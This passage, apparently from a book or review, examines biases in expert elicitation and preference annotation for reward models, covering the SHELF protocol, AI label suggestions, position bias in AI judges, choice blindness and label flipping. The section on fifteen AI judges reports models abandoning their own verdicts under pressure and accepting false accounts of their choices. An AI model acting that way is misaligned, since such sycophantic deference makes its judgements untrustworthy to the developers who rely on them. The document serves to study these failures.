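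He is cautious about these results. The people on his courses were not a random sample of any population, although he randomised who got which version. The census result is the strongest because it recurred over four years with groups from several countries. The medal and taxi exercises were each run on one small course, and he hopes to repeat them.

### Questioning one expert, step by step

O'Hagan helped to develop the Sheffield protocol, or SHELF, which puts its questions in an order meant to counter these biases:

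1. The client gathers the relevant evidence in a dossier before the meeting, and the experts add anything it lacks. They review it again before judging each quantity, so that recent or familiar evidence doesn't crowd out the rest.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. Starting with the extremes is meant to make her think about the whole range before she settles on a favourite value. It doesn't matter whether she has a 95 or a 99 per cent range in mind, because these bounds play almost no part in fitting the curve.
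3. The facilitator challenges the range. The expert imagines hearing that the true value lies just outside it. If she would suspect a mistake in the report, the range is wide enough. If she could believe the report, she widens the range.
4. She gives her median. Her own bounds are now anchors, but they lie on either side of it, so O'Hagan expects their effects to cancel out.
5. She gives her quartiles, or the tertiles that divide the possibilities into three equally likely parts. Neither requires her to judge a small probability.

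Every number comes from the expert. If a facilitator asked the paediatrician how likely recovery was to take more than 30 days, the question would supply an anchor, as the census exercise did. SHELF also has a method where experts place counters in about ten bins. Experts find it easy, but SHELF's guidance advises against it because the bins can lead to the range-frequency compromise and experts are tempted to arrange the counters in a nice shape.

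The evidence for these steps is uneven. O'Hagan says nobody can tell which of the leading protocols is most accurate. A proper trial would need many real experts, assigned at random to different protocols, and quantities whose true values later became known. Much of the existing evidence covers only one part of an elicitation, such as a single probability, and comes from people who aren't experts. O'Hagan cites no separate trial of the dossier or of the challenge to the range. The argument that anchors cancel out is weaker when the expert's distribution is lopsided. If the paediatrician's plausible range ran from 5 days to 60, its midpoint would be 32.5 days, well above her median of 20.

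Researchers have tested range questions more thoroughly. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) asked 79 specialists in disease or ecology for a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and then their confidence that the range contained the true value. When adjusted to a common confidence level of 80 per cent, the ranges contained the true value 68.1 per cent of the time. The researchers consider this much better than earlier results and credit the last question, which lets experts state their own confidence instead of aiming for a fixed level. However, their estimate of its benefit is imprecise.

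That study didn't isolate the effect of asking for the range first, but three later online experiments with members of the public in Canada and the United States did. The order made no significant difference to the width of people's ranges or to how often the ranges contained the truth. When the experimenters pooled the results, best guesses were slightly more accurate if the range came first. Starting with the range takes no extra work when the facilitator needs one anyway, but it does little to reduce overconfidence.

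A larger change to the question may help more. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer tool that asks people to make choices instead of estimates, then takes their range to be the values those choices haven't ruled out. In four experiments, the tool produced much less overconfidence than eight methods of direct estimation, and more accurate best guesses. This is encouraging for annotation, which also relies on choices, but the experiments scored people against true values.

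Researchers can test elicitation protocols with real experts. In *Quantifying Expert Opinion in the UK Water Industry* (Garthwaite and O'Hagan, 2000), 32 experts at three water companies estimated the cost of refurbishing pumping stations and the length of unrecorded sewers, and the researchers compared these estimates with the actual figures. O'Hagan still calls testing protocols a neglected area.

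### AI suggestions on the screen

Developers and researchers sometimes save effort by having an AI system propose labels for people to review. This is the opposite of letting every number come from the expert, because the annotator sees an answer before forming one. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect in an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses beforehand.

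In the main part of the study, crowdworkers read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination. They marked which of 20 themes applied to each, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. A control group worked unaided. A second group saw a list of tags produced by GPT-4, headed "Suggested tags". A third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw the suggested tags already highlighted. Five people in each group annotated every quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

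The majority label among unaided annotators matched 40 per cent of GPT-4's suggestions. When annotators could see the suggestions, agreement rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on the format. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI did not meaningfully reduce this effect. The suggestions also changed the mix of labels. Unaided annotators found people basing their vaccine decisions on data in 4 of the 200 quotes, while those who saw the plain list found it in 19, enough to give a health department a different picture of its public.

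Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right labels and penalises wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The score rose because people's labels had moved towards GPT-4's, not because the model had improved. Llama 3.1's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people saw its suggestions.

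The annotators may have learned something from the suggestions, since twenty themes are a lot to remember and a reminder could help a careful person notice one she had missed. People with suggestions felt more confident and failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group. But they were no faster, though speed is a common reason for using suggestions. They averaged between 66 and 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 for the control group, but part of that time went on an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

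Nobody can fully separate help from anchoring on a subjective task, because there is no independent set of correct labels. Agreement among annotators doesn't separate them either. Five unaided annotators unanimously agreed with only 8 per cent of GPT-4's suggestions, but unanimous agreement was 38 per cent when the screen had already highlighted the suggestions. A developer who took agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the anchored labels.

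### Ratings against rankings

The form of the question can change the answer even when no suggestion is on the screen. An annotator can rate each response separately or compare two directly. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on the same responses. They converted the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, into rankings, so a response rated 5 ranked above one rated 4. The two formats gave different preferences in 59.4 per cent of 500 human comparisons. For GPT-3.5, which judged about 42,000 pairs, the rate was 58 per cent.

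Most of the disagreements between the two formats involve ties. In 14.2 per cent of the human comparisons, the two formats favoured different responses. In another 45 per cent, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. Ties are common with ratings because people gave most responses high marks, so both responses in a pair often got the same mark.

People also disagree when the format stays the same. On rankings, a fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three others 62.7 per cent of the time, on a measure that gives half a point when only one of the two judgements is "equal". Ratings and rankings match about 63 per cent of the time on the same measure. Most of the headline figure may therefore reflect ties and ordinary disagreement, with the format adding little overall.

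Format can still matter in particular cases. In one example, annotators comparing two responses chose the denser one and found the other dull, while those rating the responses separately marked the dense one down. The evaluation format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the results with those of a rival model, the picks based on rankings won 11.2 percentage points more often than the untrained system's responses, and those based on ratings won 5.3 points more often. When people rated the responses instead, rankings no longer had an advantage, with a gain of 4.3 points against 5.0 for ratings.

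Small changes in wording can matter too. In a survey of 15 people by Ghafouri and colleagues, harm ratings on a 100-point scale differed by an average of 17.7 points within two pairs of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording.

### First place, last place

Survey researchers have long known that people tend to favour options at the start or end of a list, so they shuffle the options. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) recommends doing the same when an AI system is the annotator. Data from Bansal and colleagues provide only weak evidence that order affects people's choices when they compare AI responses. Their annotators preferred the second response in 37.1 per cent of comparisons and the first in 32.0 per cent, but the gap could easily be chance, and nobody swapped the order to check.

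AI judges are easier to test, because a researcher can show them the same pair twice in opposite orders. A judge that picks the first response both times is choosing by position, and at least one of its verdicts is wrong. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, ran this test on four AI judges, using pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the judges had to choose a winner, between 24 and 53 per cent of verdicts changed when the order was reversed, depending on the judge and the layout. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. With the article at the top, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first position in both orders about 52 times as often as it chose the second in both. With the article at the bottom, it chose the second position in both orders 3.6 times as often as the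 first.

The effect of order varies widely in other studies. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested AI judges in several languages, found that they kept 64.8 per cent of their verdicts when the answers were swapped. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), order decided a median of 40 per cent of choices, with a range of 8 to 84 per cent. The model in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) changed its answer in fewer than 9 per cent of pairs, and which position it favoured depended on the question. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17, which is consistent with chance, but order had a significant effect on 24 of the 29 questions for both judges. A judge can look balanced overall because it favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others.

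Shuffling therefore removes the average lean but leaves a good deal of noise. Suppose a judge would prefer A to B on the merits 75 per cent of the time, but order alone decides 40 per cent of its verdicts. With the order shuffled, A wins

0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 50% = 65%

of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap falls from 1.10 to 0.62. If every gap shrank by the same factor, tuning would largely compensate. But *PRIMEAPE* found a stronger lean when judges assessed relevance than when they assessed naturalness, so a reward model trained on such verdicts could end up giving relevance too little weight.

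Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option and had the judges consider each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes cut the disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent in every setting. Some of this gain may come from flips that turned into ties, because "Equal" in both orders didn't count as disagreement. The judges became more consistent, but the test doesn't show that they came closer to human opinion.

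Rating one response at a time avoids the problem of order. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges' preferences with human choices. On harmlessness, GPT-4's ratings agreed with people 79 per cent of the time, but its direct comparisons agreed only 56 per cent of the time. On helpfulness there was almost no difference. Position bias may explain part of the harmlessness gap, because the study averaged each comparison over both orders, so a judge that always picked the response in the same position would have scored 50 per cent. These results are for AI judges and don't show that people should switch to ratings.

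### Repair by design and repair by model

Swapping the order or hiding a suggestion is a repair by design. It takes effect before or during the answering, and the developer doesn't need to know which answers are wrong. A repair by model corrects for the bias afterwards. Falconer and colleagues describe methods of this kind in prior elicitation, which learn an expert's habitual errors from her past estimates and correct her new ones. This is possible only when somebody knows the true values of the quantities she estimated before.

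Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a repair by model for annotation. They begin with a more general form of the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(r_A − r_B))).

The number b measures how reliably people choose the response with the higher reward, and is separate from the β that penalises divergence during training. At b = 1 this is the ordinary formula, and at b = 0 every choice is a coin toss. Developers normally use one value for all the data. Horter and colleagues instead have an AI judge estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a given choice, and set

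b = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which b falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a b of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. The judge looks at the response the annotator chose as well as the question, so a person who avoids a well-known trap keeps nearly full weight.

Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer and one chooses the sound answer. If all four choices have the same b, the biased answer gets the higher reward, whatever that value is, because more annotators chose it. If b can vary between choices, the sound answer gets the higher reward when its b is more than three times that of the biased choices. The AI judge therefore doesn't need to be certain, but it does need to distinguish clearly between biased and sound choices.

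The experiments matched this pattern. Horter and colleagues used simulated annotators and questions with known answers, covering 29 biases, and made the biased answer the preferred one three times out of four. Before this training, the system gave the right answer 42.4 per cent of the time. Training with a fixed b reduced that to about 1.7 per cent, while adjusting b for each choice raised it to 67.6 per cent. The latter figure fell to 53.5 per cent when biased choices outnumbered sound ones by five to one.

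The method depends on the judge recognising the bias. For the four biases where the judge was right less than 55 per cent of the time, results improved by no more than one percentage point. The judge also needed 20 examples with known answers for each type of bias, to correct it when it had the direction of the bias backwards. Such examples exist for errors of logic. In one famous problem, people say that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. There is no similar proof that an annotator has put too much weight on politeness or caution.

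Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI system decide which human preferences to discount risks paternalism. They reply that they intervene only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. That defence holds for sunk costs and the gambler's fallacy, but it is much weaker for values, where an AI judge could mistake an unusual opinion for a bias. Human data would then drift towards the model's view, as in Schroeder's experiment, but the annotators would not see it happen.

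Another kind of repair works inside the reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that the position of the correct option affected the accuracy of every reward model tested. Suppressing the internal signals that encoded position reduced the effect in many cases but didn't remove it. Repairs that rely on a model are most useful for old datasets, because nobody can go back and ask the questions differently. For new data, shuffling the order is easier and doesn't require a theory of which answers are mistaken.

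### What fits on an annotation screen

The rule that the first answer should come from the respondent applies directly to annotation. Annotators can give their own judgement before they see an AI suggestion and then revise it, and the developer can keep both answers. If a project needs suggestions from the start, the developer can measure their effect on the labels by having a separate group work without them. The developer can also show half the annotators each pair in the opposite order, which adds no work. Showing the same person every pair in both orders would double the work, and Falconer and colleagues list fatigue among the problems of elicitation. AI judges don't tire, so they can judge every pair in both orders with only extra computing.

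The European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at a Delphi exercise with probabilities failed. The experts had received detailed instructions by email, but their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood them. Annotators also usually work remotely from written instructions, and a short practice round with feedback would expose misunderstandings.

The sequence of bounds, median and quartiles doesn't transfer, because a choice between two responses involves no unknown quantity. The challenge to the range doesn't transfer either, because it asks the expert to imagine learning the true value. The dossier transfers only in part. Relevant studies would help an annotator check a medical claim, but on a question of values, whoever selects the evidence may also steer the answer. Time is another obstacle, since O'Hagan's experts spent a morning on training, practice and evidence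 before they judged their first quantity at 14:15, while Schroeder's annotators spent about a minute on each quote.

AI developers could easily adopt the practice of recording the questions used in elicitation. SHELF's templates document how the facilitator asked for each judgement and what the expert answered. Coyne finds that developers word and format annotation tasks very differently, and that their technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all. If developers saved the exact screen with each answer, including the order of the responses and any suggestions, later researchers could look for biases that nobody had thought of at the time.

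## Values formed while the question is being answered

A number on the screen that shifts an annotator's answer moves her away from her real view only if she already had one. If she formed her view while answering, every version of the question helped create the answer, and there is no neutral version for a developer to find.

### Articulated and basic values

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes three views of human values. People may perceive their values imperfectly, as they perceive a fever, or know them directly, as they know the multiplication table, or construct them when somebody asks. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had illustrated these views with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the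 third view. The usual mathematics of RLHF matches the first, because it treats each choice as a noisy report of a reward that already exists.

In *Knowing What You Want*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980) called it an "article of faith" among researchers that people have fairly well-defined opinions, which careful questions can bring out. Baruch Fischhoff later described a range of positions, from the view that people have articulated values ready for almost any question to the view that they have only basic values and must work out what these imply for each new case. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2012) takes the second view, on the grounds that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation. For example, an annotator may care about both honesty and kindness without having considered how frank a chatbot should be about a beginner's poem.

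### Preference reversals

In 1973 Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported an experiment they ran in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance in 12 of losing 24. The riskier bet gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer one put a higher price on the riskier one.

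Anyone who sticks to both answers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a woman prefers the safer bet but values it at $2 and the riskier one at $4. She buys the riskier bet for $4, swaps it for the safer one and sells that for $2, which leaves her with no bet and $2 less than she started with.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding in 1979. They tested for thirteen possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly around psychologists, and the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Annotators don't work under those conditions. Even if they did, penalties would only teach them to make their two answers agree, which doesn't show which answer was right.

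The form of the question seems to cause most reversals. Asking for a price in dollars draws attention to the dollars at stake, so people overprice the bet with the big prize. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. Choosing also biases people, towards whichever attribute seems most important. In a problem about road safety, 67 per cent of people chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for that programme.

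If annotators behave in the same way, they will give more weight to the quality they consider most important when they compare responses than when they rate them. This might explain some of the 14.2 per cent of comparisons in which Bansal's ratings and rankings favoured different responses, although ordinary disagreement could explain them too. We have no more reason to trust one format than the other as a measure of what people really prefer.

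### People with no opinion

Some people may have no view at all. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the debate that political scientist Philip Converse started in the 1960s. Converse compared Americans' answers to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The correlation between answers two years apart was only 0.3 to 0.5. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the correlation should have been lower over four years, but it was typically just as high.

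Converse proposed that some people held fixed views and everyone else answered at random. If so, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, and their 1958 answer should not help predict their 1960 answer. This was almost exactly right for a question about the government's role in housing and electric power, and roughly right for the others. Converse called the random answers non-attitudes. In the extreme case, up to 80 per cent of people had no real position.

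Critics replied that unstable answers don't prove that people lack views. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, argued that a person's answers can vary around a real attitude, and Christopher Achen attributed the instability to the questions rather than the people. Smith thinks both sides separated attitudes from nonattitudes too sharply, and that attitudes range from firm to nonexistent.

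He does find other evidence that many stated opinions have little basis. In one Gallup poll, 96 per cent of people had an opinion on the importance of a balanced budget, but a quarter didn't know whether the budget was balanced. When a survey explicitly offers "don't know" as an answer, the share of people who choose it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. On a 1978 question that asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, it rose from 4.7 to 22.4 per cent. An annotation task that requires a choice will record many of these people as having a preference.

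### Consistent answers without a prior view

Even consistent answers don't prove that a person has a settled view. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. The students knew that they might have to buy one. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 in the bottom fifth. The arbitrary number changed the prices but not their order, with more than 95 per cent of students valuing the keyboard above a trackball and a highly rated wine above a lesser one.

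The students may have been unsure how useful a keyboard would be, so Ariely and colleagues turned to an unpleasant noise. They played it to ninety students and asked how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Those with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with low numbers for $3.55, and both groups asked for more when the noise was longer. But their social security numbers had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise in a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and buying spoiled milk. Their dislike of the noise seems to have been real, and the arbitrary part entered when they turned it into dollars. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, similarly regard the dollar figures given in surveys on the value of public goods and in jury damage awards as expressions of attitude rather than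 economic preferences.

This gives limited support for asking annotators to compare responses instead of scoring them. Most people can easily rank a better and a worse version of the same product, but two chatbot responses often differ in several ways at once, and the annotator must decide which difference matters more.

Another experiment shows that an arbitrary starting price can affect later valuations. Forty-four students heard three different noises, each with a suggested price. Half saw prices of 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and half saw them in reverse. For the third noise, the students who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents even though the suggested price was now 10, while those who had started at 10 asked for 45 even though it was now 90. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people treat their first decision as a precedent and keep later ones in line with it. An annotator's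 first few ratings could set her scale for the whole session in the same way, so her ratings could be consistent even if the scale was arbitrary.

Agreement between people can also mislead. When groups of six to eight students bid against one another in an auction, the bids within each group converged. But the bids of groups that had started from a high price stayed far from those of groups that had started from a low one.

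### Architects and archaeologists

Even if people construct their preferences, a questioner can help them do it well. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare eliciting preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and propose a "building code" to guard against faults in construction. Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel (1990), in *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, tried something similar with members of the West German public on long-term energy policy. The participants' intuitive judgements often conflicted with a formal model of their values, but they were eager to resolve the conflicts and did so. This is encouraging, although the researchers had selected the participants, and a consistent answer is not necessarily a good one.

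Payne and colleagues add that the code must depend on whether the purpose is prediction or design. A developer who wants to predict what users will like at first sight should ask annotators for quick reactions, under conditions like the users' own. A developer deciding how a system ought to treat a suicidal teenager needs people to think carefully before they answer, so the same dataset can hardly serve both purposes.

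Experts construct their probabilities too. Ariely and colleagues note that anchoring studies seem to show that people lack ready-made distributions for unknown quantities, and Slovic says that elicitation often constructs beliefs as well as preferences. The paediatrician in the earlier example had surely never thought about her lower quartile for recovery times until the facilitator asked. The Sheffield protocol, with its dossier and careful order of questions, helps her form a belief, and nobody concludes from this that her distribution is worthless.

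So a developer can't dismiss people's answers about values merely because they were formed on the spot. But values have no answer key, so the developer can judge those answers only by the procedure that produced them. Slovic concludes the same about decision analysis, writing that truth "ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome". By that standard, comparisons made in a minute each, with no information about the trade-offs, are a weak basis for a reward model.

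### Annotators who defend a choice they didn't make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, looked for constructed preferences in annotation itself. The method comes from research on choice blindness, people's failure to notice when their choice has been swapped for another. In the original 2005 study, participants chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters sometimes handed them the one they had rejected. Participants missed 87 per cent of these swaps, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

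Wu recruited 50 people online. Each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of annotators' choices. After some of the comparisons, a page displayed the response they had picked and asked them to explain why it was better. In four of the 20 comparisons, the page instead displayed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went unreported. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page displayed the rejected response, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, the same person praised it for being specific and accurate.

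Wu's sample of 50 people is large enough to establish that most swaps go unreported, but too small to show which kinds of people or questions are most affected. Wu gives a 95 per cent interval of 86 to 94 per cent for the unreported share. This interval treats the 200 trials as independent, although each person contributed four and only 11 people reported any swap. The true interval is therefore somewhat wider, but still well above half.

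An unreported swap doesn't show that the person had no preference. The written explanations fell into four groups:

| What the explanation contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fitted the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Vague praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

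About a third of the explanations still described the original choice. These people seem to have remembered what they liked and not noticed that the text had changed. Only about a fifth of the explanations defended the swapped text on its own merits, and even those people may have only weakly preferred their original choice. Some people may have noticed a swap and said nothing. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had let all four of their swaps pass described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The shares of explanations are approximate because AI models sorted them, with a manual check.

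The 91 per cent also doesn't measure how many labels are wrong. Each participant had made a choice before the swap, and ordinary annotation software doesn't switch the record afterwards. The experiment mainly shows that written explanations are a poor check on a label, since people will often explain whatever choice they are shown as theirs. Wu has better evidence of weak preferences in another figure: participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. Testing whether people's preferences are stable would require showing them the same pairs again, which Wu leaves for later work.

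### Fifteen AI judges

Wu then tested whether AI judges would do better. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs and gave their reasons. The experimenter calmly replied as though the model had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it in at most 1.5 per cent of cases. The other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33 per cent of the time.

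The models could look back at their own reasons, which were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first state only a choice, without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false account significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose the most, from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still caught nearly every mistake.

Open pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but called the other response much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4 per cent of the time. This figure covers thirteen of the fifteen models, because a coding error invalidated the test for the other two. The models apparently could retrieve their earlier choice but abandoned it anyway, which looks more like deference than forgetting. All fifteen are older than the leading models of late 2026, and a developer who collects single verdicts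 and never challenges them avoids this problem.

### Flipped labels

In the third experiment, Wu measured how much unstable labels harm reward models. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF and flipped a random share of the labels, so that the rejected response counted as the chosen one. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on this data, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion, and tested both on unflipped comparisons.

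Pairwise accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the response that people chose, and the reward margin is how much higher that score is on average. The margin halved when Wu had flipped 16.3 per cent of the labels for DeBERTa and 32.6 per cent for Gemma. Accuracy fell only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of the labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent flipped.

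The Bradley-Terry model explains much of this. Suppose 90 per cent of annotators prefer A to B. If a random 30 per cent of the labels are flipped, A's share becomes

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%.

The reward gap falls from 2.20 to 0.66, but A still has the higher reward. Random flips shrink the gaps but don't change the order as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. As with noisy annotators, tuning β can offset some of the shrinkage, so halving the gap doesn't mean the reward model is half as good.

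Wu therefore also tested the reward models in use. For each of 200 prompts, a reward model picked the best of up to 64 responses, and the model trained on unflipped labels scored its picks. The advantage over picking at random shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and it inevitably vanished at 50 per cent, because labels flipped half the time contain no information. Wu also warns that every reward model's own scores rose as it chose from more responses, however corrupted the model was. This was inevitable too, since the highest of 64 scores tends to beat the highest of 8 whatever the scores mean, but it will still mislead a developer who watches only those scores.

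The damage depended on which labels were wrong. Flipping the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30 per cent with the largest margins left most of it intact. Wu argues that preferences are also easiest to overturn when the margin is small. The evidence for that comes from the AI judges, because the human experiment didn't measure how strongly people preferred their choice.

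The experiment doesn't measure how many labels in real datasets are unstable. Wu estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of HH-RLHF's labels were wrong before any were flipped. The larger of the two reward models was less affected by the flipping, and commercial reward models are much larger than both.

### Four kinds of answer

Wu changed labels deliberately, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in existing data. They sort annotators' answers into four kinds.

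| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view | Large swings when the same item comes up again | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view built from whatever stands out | Different answers to equivalent wordings | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | High marks for obvious failures | Fix the task or screen annotators |
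| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not fully settled | Stable over time and across wordings | Use it for training |

To tell them apart, they recommend checking whether a person's answers stay consistent over time, across equivalent wordings and related questions, and when the order changes. These checks can't detect when people consistently read the question differently from one another. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may pass every test.

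The first dataset was PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the greeting "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the same person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

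They made these classifications partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistent rating of a greeting was classified as a non-attitude. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so the figures don't show how common each kind is overall. Their broader count for PRISM, 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, also needs care, because only 65 of the 136 involved identical replies, and a person may reasonably give different replies different scores.

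The second dataset was PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system would be. It contained three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7 per cent of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a nearly equivalent request. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred 22 and 24 per cent of the time for the two technical pairs, but 5 per cent of the time for the pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. People seem to have relied most on the wording for the subjects they knew least about.

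Ghafouri and colleagues' own 15-person survey on wording adds little. Only one of its two pairs of prompts produced a significant difference. Two participants (about 13 per cent) gave equivalent prompts scores at least 15 points apart. That is hard to reconcile with the reported average shift of 17.7 points, unless those two participants' scores shifted across most of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the survey as small and supplementary, and it can't show how common such effects are.

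### Does filtering remove real views?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that amount. They conclude that inconsistency is not random noise, because inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient.

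One could object that the filter has removed people with real and more lenient views. The objection has force because of how this analysis measured inconsistency. It didn't use repeated questions. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, it calculated

inconsistency = (variance of her ratings within the theme) / (variance expected in a random group of her ratings).

A low ratio means that the annotator gave similar scores to everything on the same theme, but requests on one theme can differ widely in how harmful they are. Suppose five requests about self-harm range from a worried parent's question to a demand for instructions. An annotator who rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 has a variance of 800, while one who rates them all 100 has a variance of zero. The second is more consistent by this measure, though the first may have read more carefully. A filter based on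 it could favour people who condemn whole topics, which would also help explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that age, politics, education and similar traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter probably doesn't remove any particular social group. But in a simulation that drew five annotators for each prompt, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdicts on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. Some borderline verdicts would change with any half, so a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how much of the effect is due to inconsistency. The researchers acknowledge that filtering can discard valid answers, and that nobody yet knows whether it produces better reward models.

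Filtering on repeated questions would be fairer, but it has a problem of its own. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B weakly, and would choose A 75 per cent of the time. Asked twice, she chooses A both times with probability 0.5625 and B both times with probability 0.0625. If the developer keeps only the answers that match, A's share rises to

0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 90%.

Keeping only the answers a person repeats when asked again doubles the reward gap, from 1.10 to 2.20, which makes a weak preference look strong. It also keeps half the answers of someone who has no view and answers at random, because she will still match herself half the time. Keeping every answer avoids the exaggeration, because the Bradley-Terry model already allows for people who waver.

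Repeating a question also can't show why people's answers waver. If everyone has a 75 per cent chance of choosing A over B each time, people will repeat their answer 62.5 per cent of the time. The rate is the same if a quarter of them have a fixed view and the rest toss a coin. Removing people makes sense only when there is evidence besides inconsistency that they aren't trying, such as giving high marks to a reply that merely repeats the question.

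### Repeats, "no opinion" and strength

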